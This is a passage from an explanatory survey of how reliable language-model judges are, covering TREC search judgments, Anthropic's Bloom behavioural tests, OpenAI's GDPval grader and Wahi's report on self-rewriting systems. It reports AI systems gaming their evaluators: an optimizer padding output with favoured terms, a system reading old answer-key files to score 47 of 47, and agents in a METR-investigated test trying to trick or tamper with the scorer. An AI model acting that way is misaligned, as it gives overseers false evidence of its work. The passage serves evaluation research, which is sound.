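Using a language model's grades inside a search system can also be a real improvement. When the team used such grades to reorder the results of a standard system, it rose from 9th place to 4th in the human ranking. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did this with UMBRELA's own grades. The runs' scores from human assessors rose consistently, but the machine became worse at telling which runs were best:

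| Runs compared | Tau between human and machine rankings, as submitted | Tau after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs among the top five reordered runs (tau = −0.40). Twelve runs scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the machine's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

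The low correlations among the top-ranked runs may exaggerate the machine's errors. People graded only 27 topics, and the best runs have similar scores, so small random differences can change their order. A second human assessor might also have ranked them differently, but Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the time and money to have two people grade the same topics. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the run that fell from 5th to 28th, because its makers had set out to produce that result.

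Soboroff, who works at NIST and co-wrote the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, raises a more general objection in a personal capacity. A search system loses points if it finds a relevant document that the answer key lists as irrelevant. If a language model writes the key, even a better system can't score higher than that model would.

In a 2001 experiment that shows how this can happen, he and two colleagues marked random documents from the pool as relevant and scored the runs against them. The best systems then looked like the worst. The random judgments favoured documents that many systems had returned, while the best systems succeeded by finding documents that the others had missed.

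Hernández-Orallo makes the same argument about human judges, who can't recognise performance beyond their own. The argument is weaker for human judges of search results, because a search engine exists to find what people consider useful. Soboroff also accepts that a machine judge can be useful if it has information that the systems lack, such as examples of relevant documents for the topic.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that human assessors graded documents for 22 topics and a group of language models produced a separate set of grades. Ranking the runs by each set of grades put the same ten at the top, with the same two in first and second place. But the two rankings disagreed on the order of 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten, which gives a tau of 0.51, the same as for the top 20 a year earlier.

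Another 2025 track tested how well search systems could predict which language models could answer a given question. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organisers had planned for assessors to grade the models' answers. Instead, NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared every model's response with them. GPT-5 therefore had information that the models lacked and did not have to grade from its training alone.

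### Anthropic's behavioural tests

Laboratories also test how their models behave, and they have even less ground truth for this than search researchers do. Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025 to measure how often a model behaves in a particular way, such as encouraging a user's delusions or sabotaging a task. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages, all of which language models carry out:

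1. **Understanding:** A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any examples, and explains what the test should measure.
2. **Ideation:** It writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, including the situation, the user and the testee's instructions.
3. **Rollout:** It plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the testee, adapting to the replies until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
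4. **Judgment:** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. People still specify the behaviour and read sample conversations to check whether the scenarios capture it. The team produced tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models.

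To check the judge, the developers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus agreed with the developers most consistently on very low and very high scores, which matter most for the elicitation rate.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these two models had an advantage, because the team had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes those models made. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to establish whether the judge is reliable for any one behaviour.

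In a second check, the researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, then tested them alongside unaltered versions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks but reported no difference for the tenth, self-promotion. This was probably correct, because the researchers read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as much. However, a quirk that a model is instructed to display may be easier to detect than one that emerges from training.

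The results also depended on which model acted as the tester, conducting the conversations. For a quirk called "increasing pep", the average scores of the altered and unaltered models differed by about six points with most testers but by only one point with GPT-5. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean the tester failed to bring out the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ask anyone who reports a Bloom result to include the settings that produced it.

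### Grading professional work

Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, a version of GPT-5, agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The grader agreed with the experts most often on work from weak models, which the experts rejected more often. A grader that always chose the professional's work would also agree with the experts more often there, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the grader judged that work more skilfully. The grader agreed with the experts less often on work from OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' known tendency to favour their own answers.

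OpenAI offers the grader to the public as a cheaper and faster alternative, but relies on experts for its own headline results.

Patwardhan and colleagues also used GPT-5 as a judge to improve the model's work, having it pick the best of four attempts at each task. They gave the model a new prompt to check its files for errors and bad formatting. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the prompt. Human experts scored the final work, so the gain can't be due to GPT-5's bias toward its own choices.

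### When the judge's score becomes the target

Developers who use a machine judge's score as a training reward often have no independent check on that score, so they can't easily tell better work from work that the judge overrates.

Even random errors in a judge's scores can make a system seem to improve. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a system that are all equally good, and the judge's score for each is typically off by 5 points in a random direction. On average, the highest-scoring version will appear about 12.5 points better than it is. Scoring that version again on new items would remove this false gain, but it would not remove a gain that comes from the judge consistently overrating a certain style.

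*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on commercial systems, mostly for contract review and compliance checking, that rewrite their own instructions. A language model proposes changes to the instructions, and the system keeps those that don't lower its test score. This rewards the same kind of exploitation as retraining the underlying model would, even though the model itself doesn't change.

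In one case, a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain terms. An optimizer changed the system so that it began every explanation with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

Other failures came from the software around the judge. A program reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions when loading them, so the system lost points for correctly reporting that a contract lacked required tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the instructions. On another test, the system found old result files that contained the answer key and scored 47 out of 47. Without access to those files, it scored 68.1%.

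A faulty test item exposed the cheating. Its answer key required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer of the contract would do. Wahi now recommends planting such items in tests, so that a perfect score would suggest cheating.

In another project, Wahi tried six versions of the instructions for a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. Four revisions of the rubric brought no clear improvement. The sixth version required the judge to give its reasons before its score, and exact matches with the reference scores rose from 23 to 28. That was only three more than the first version's 25, and Wahi ran each version once.

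Senior engineers provided those reference scores for 15 directories, and a language model that Wahi had adjusted to match the engineers provided them for the other 39. The improvement may therefore reflect closer agreement between two models. Wahi acknowledges this weakness. It doesn't affect all of the paper's evidence, because the labels for the contract and compliance tests originally came from human reviewers.

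Wahi's main remedy is to prioritize deterministic checks (fixed rules that a program applies) over a language model's judgment. The program rejects any change that breaks the output format, adds too many examples or tells the system to open files. A language model reviews the remaining changes but can't overrule the program. The system then repeats the test and undoes any change that lowers the pass rate.

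In about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The language-model reviewer had approved six of them before the pass rate fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. But repeating the test would not have caught the standard passage of favoured terms, because adding it raised the pass rate. The program's other rules might not have caught it either.

Keeping some items hidden from the optimizer has the same limit. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible items and by 10.5 points, or two items, on the 19 hidden ones. This is some evidence that the optimizer had not just memorised the visible items, but the same judge scored both sets, so the changes may merely have suited that judge.

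In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test that July. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

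Case reports can show that a failure happened, but not how often such failures occur. Wahi recorded problems that came up during other work and warns against using them to estimate frequencies. The 13 blocked or reversed changes are also an incomplete count, because they exclude any change that wrongly passed every check.

Wahi also did not run the same systems with human raters instead of the machine judge. People might have noticed that every explanation began with the same passage, but they can also reward confident or familiar wording. A person marking answers against the reversed labels could have made the same mistake as the machine.
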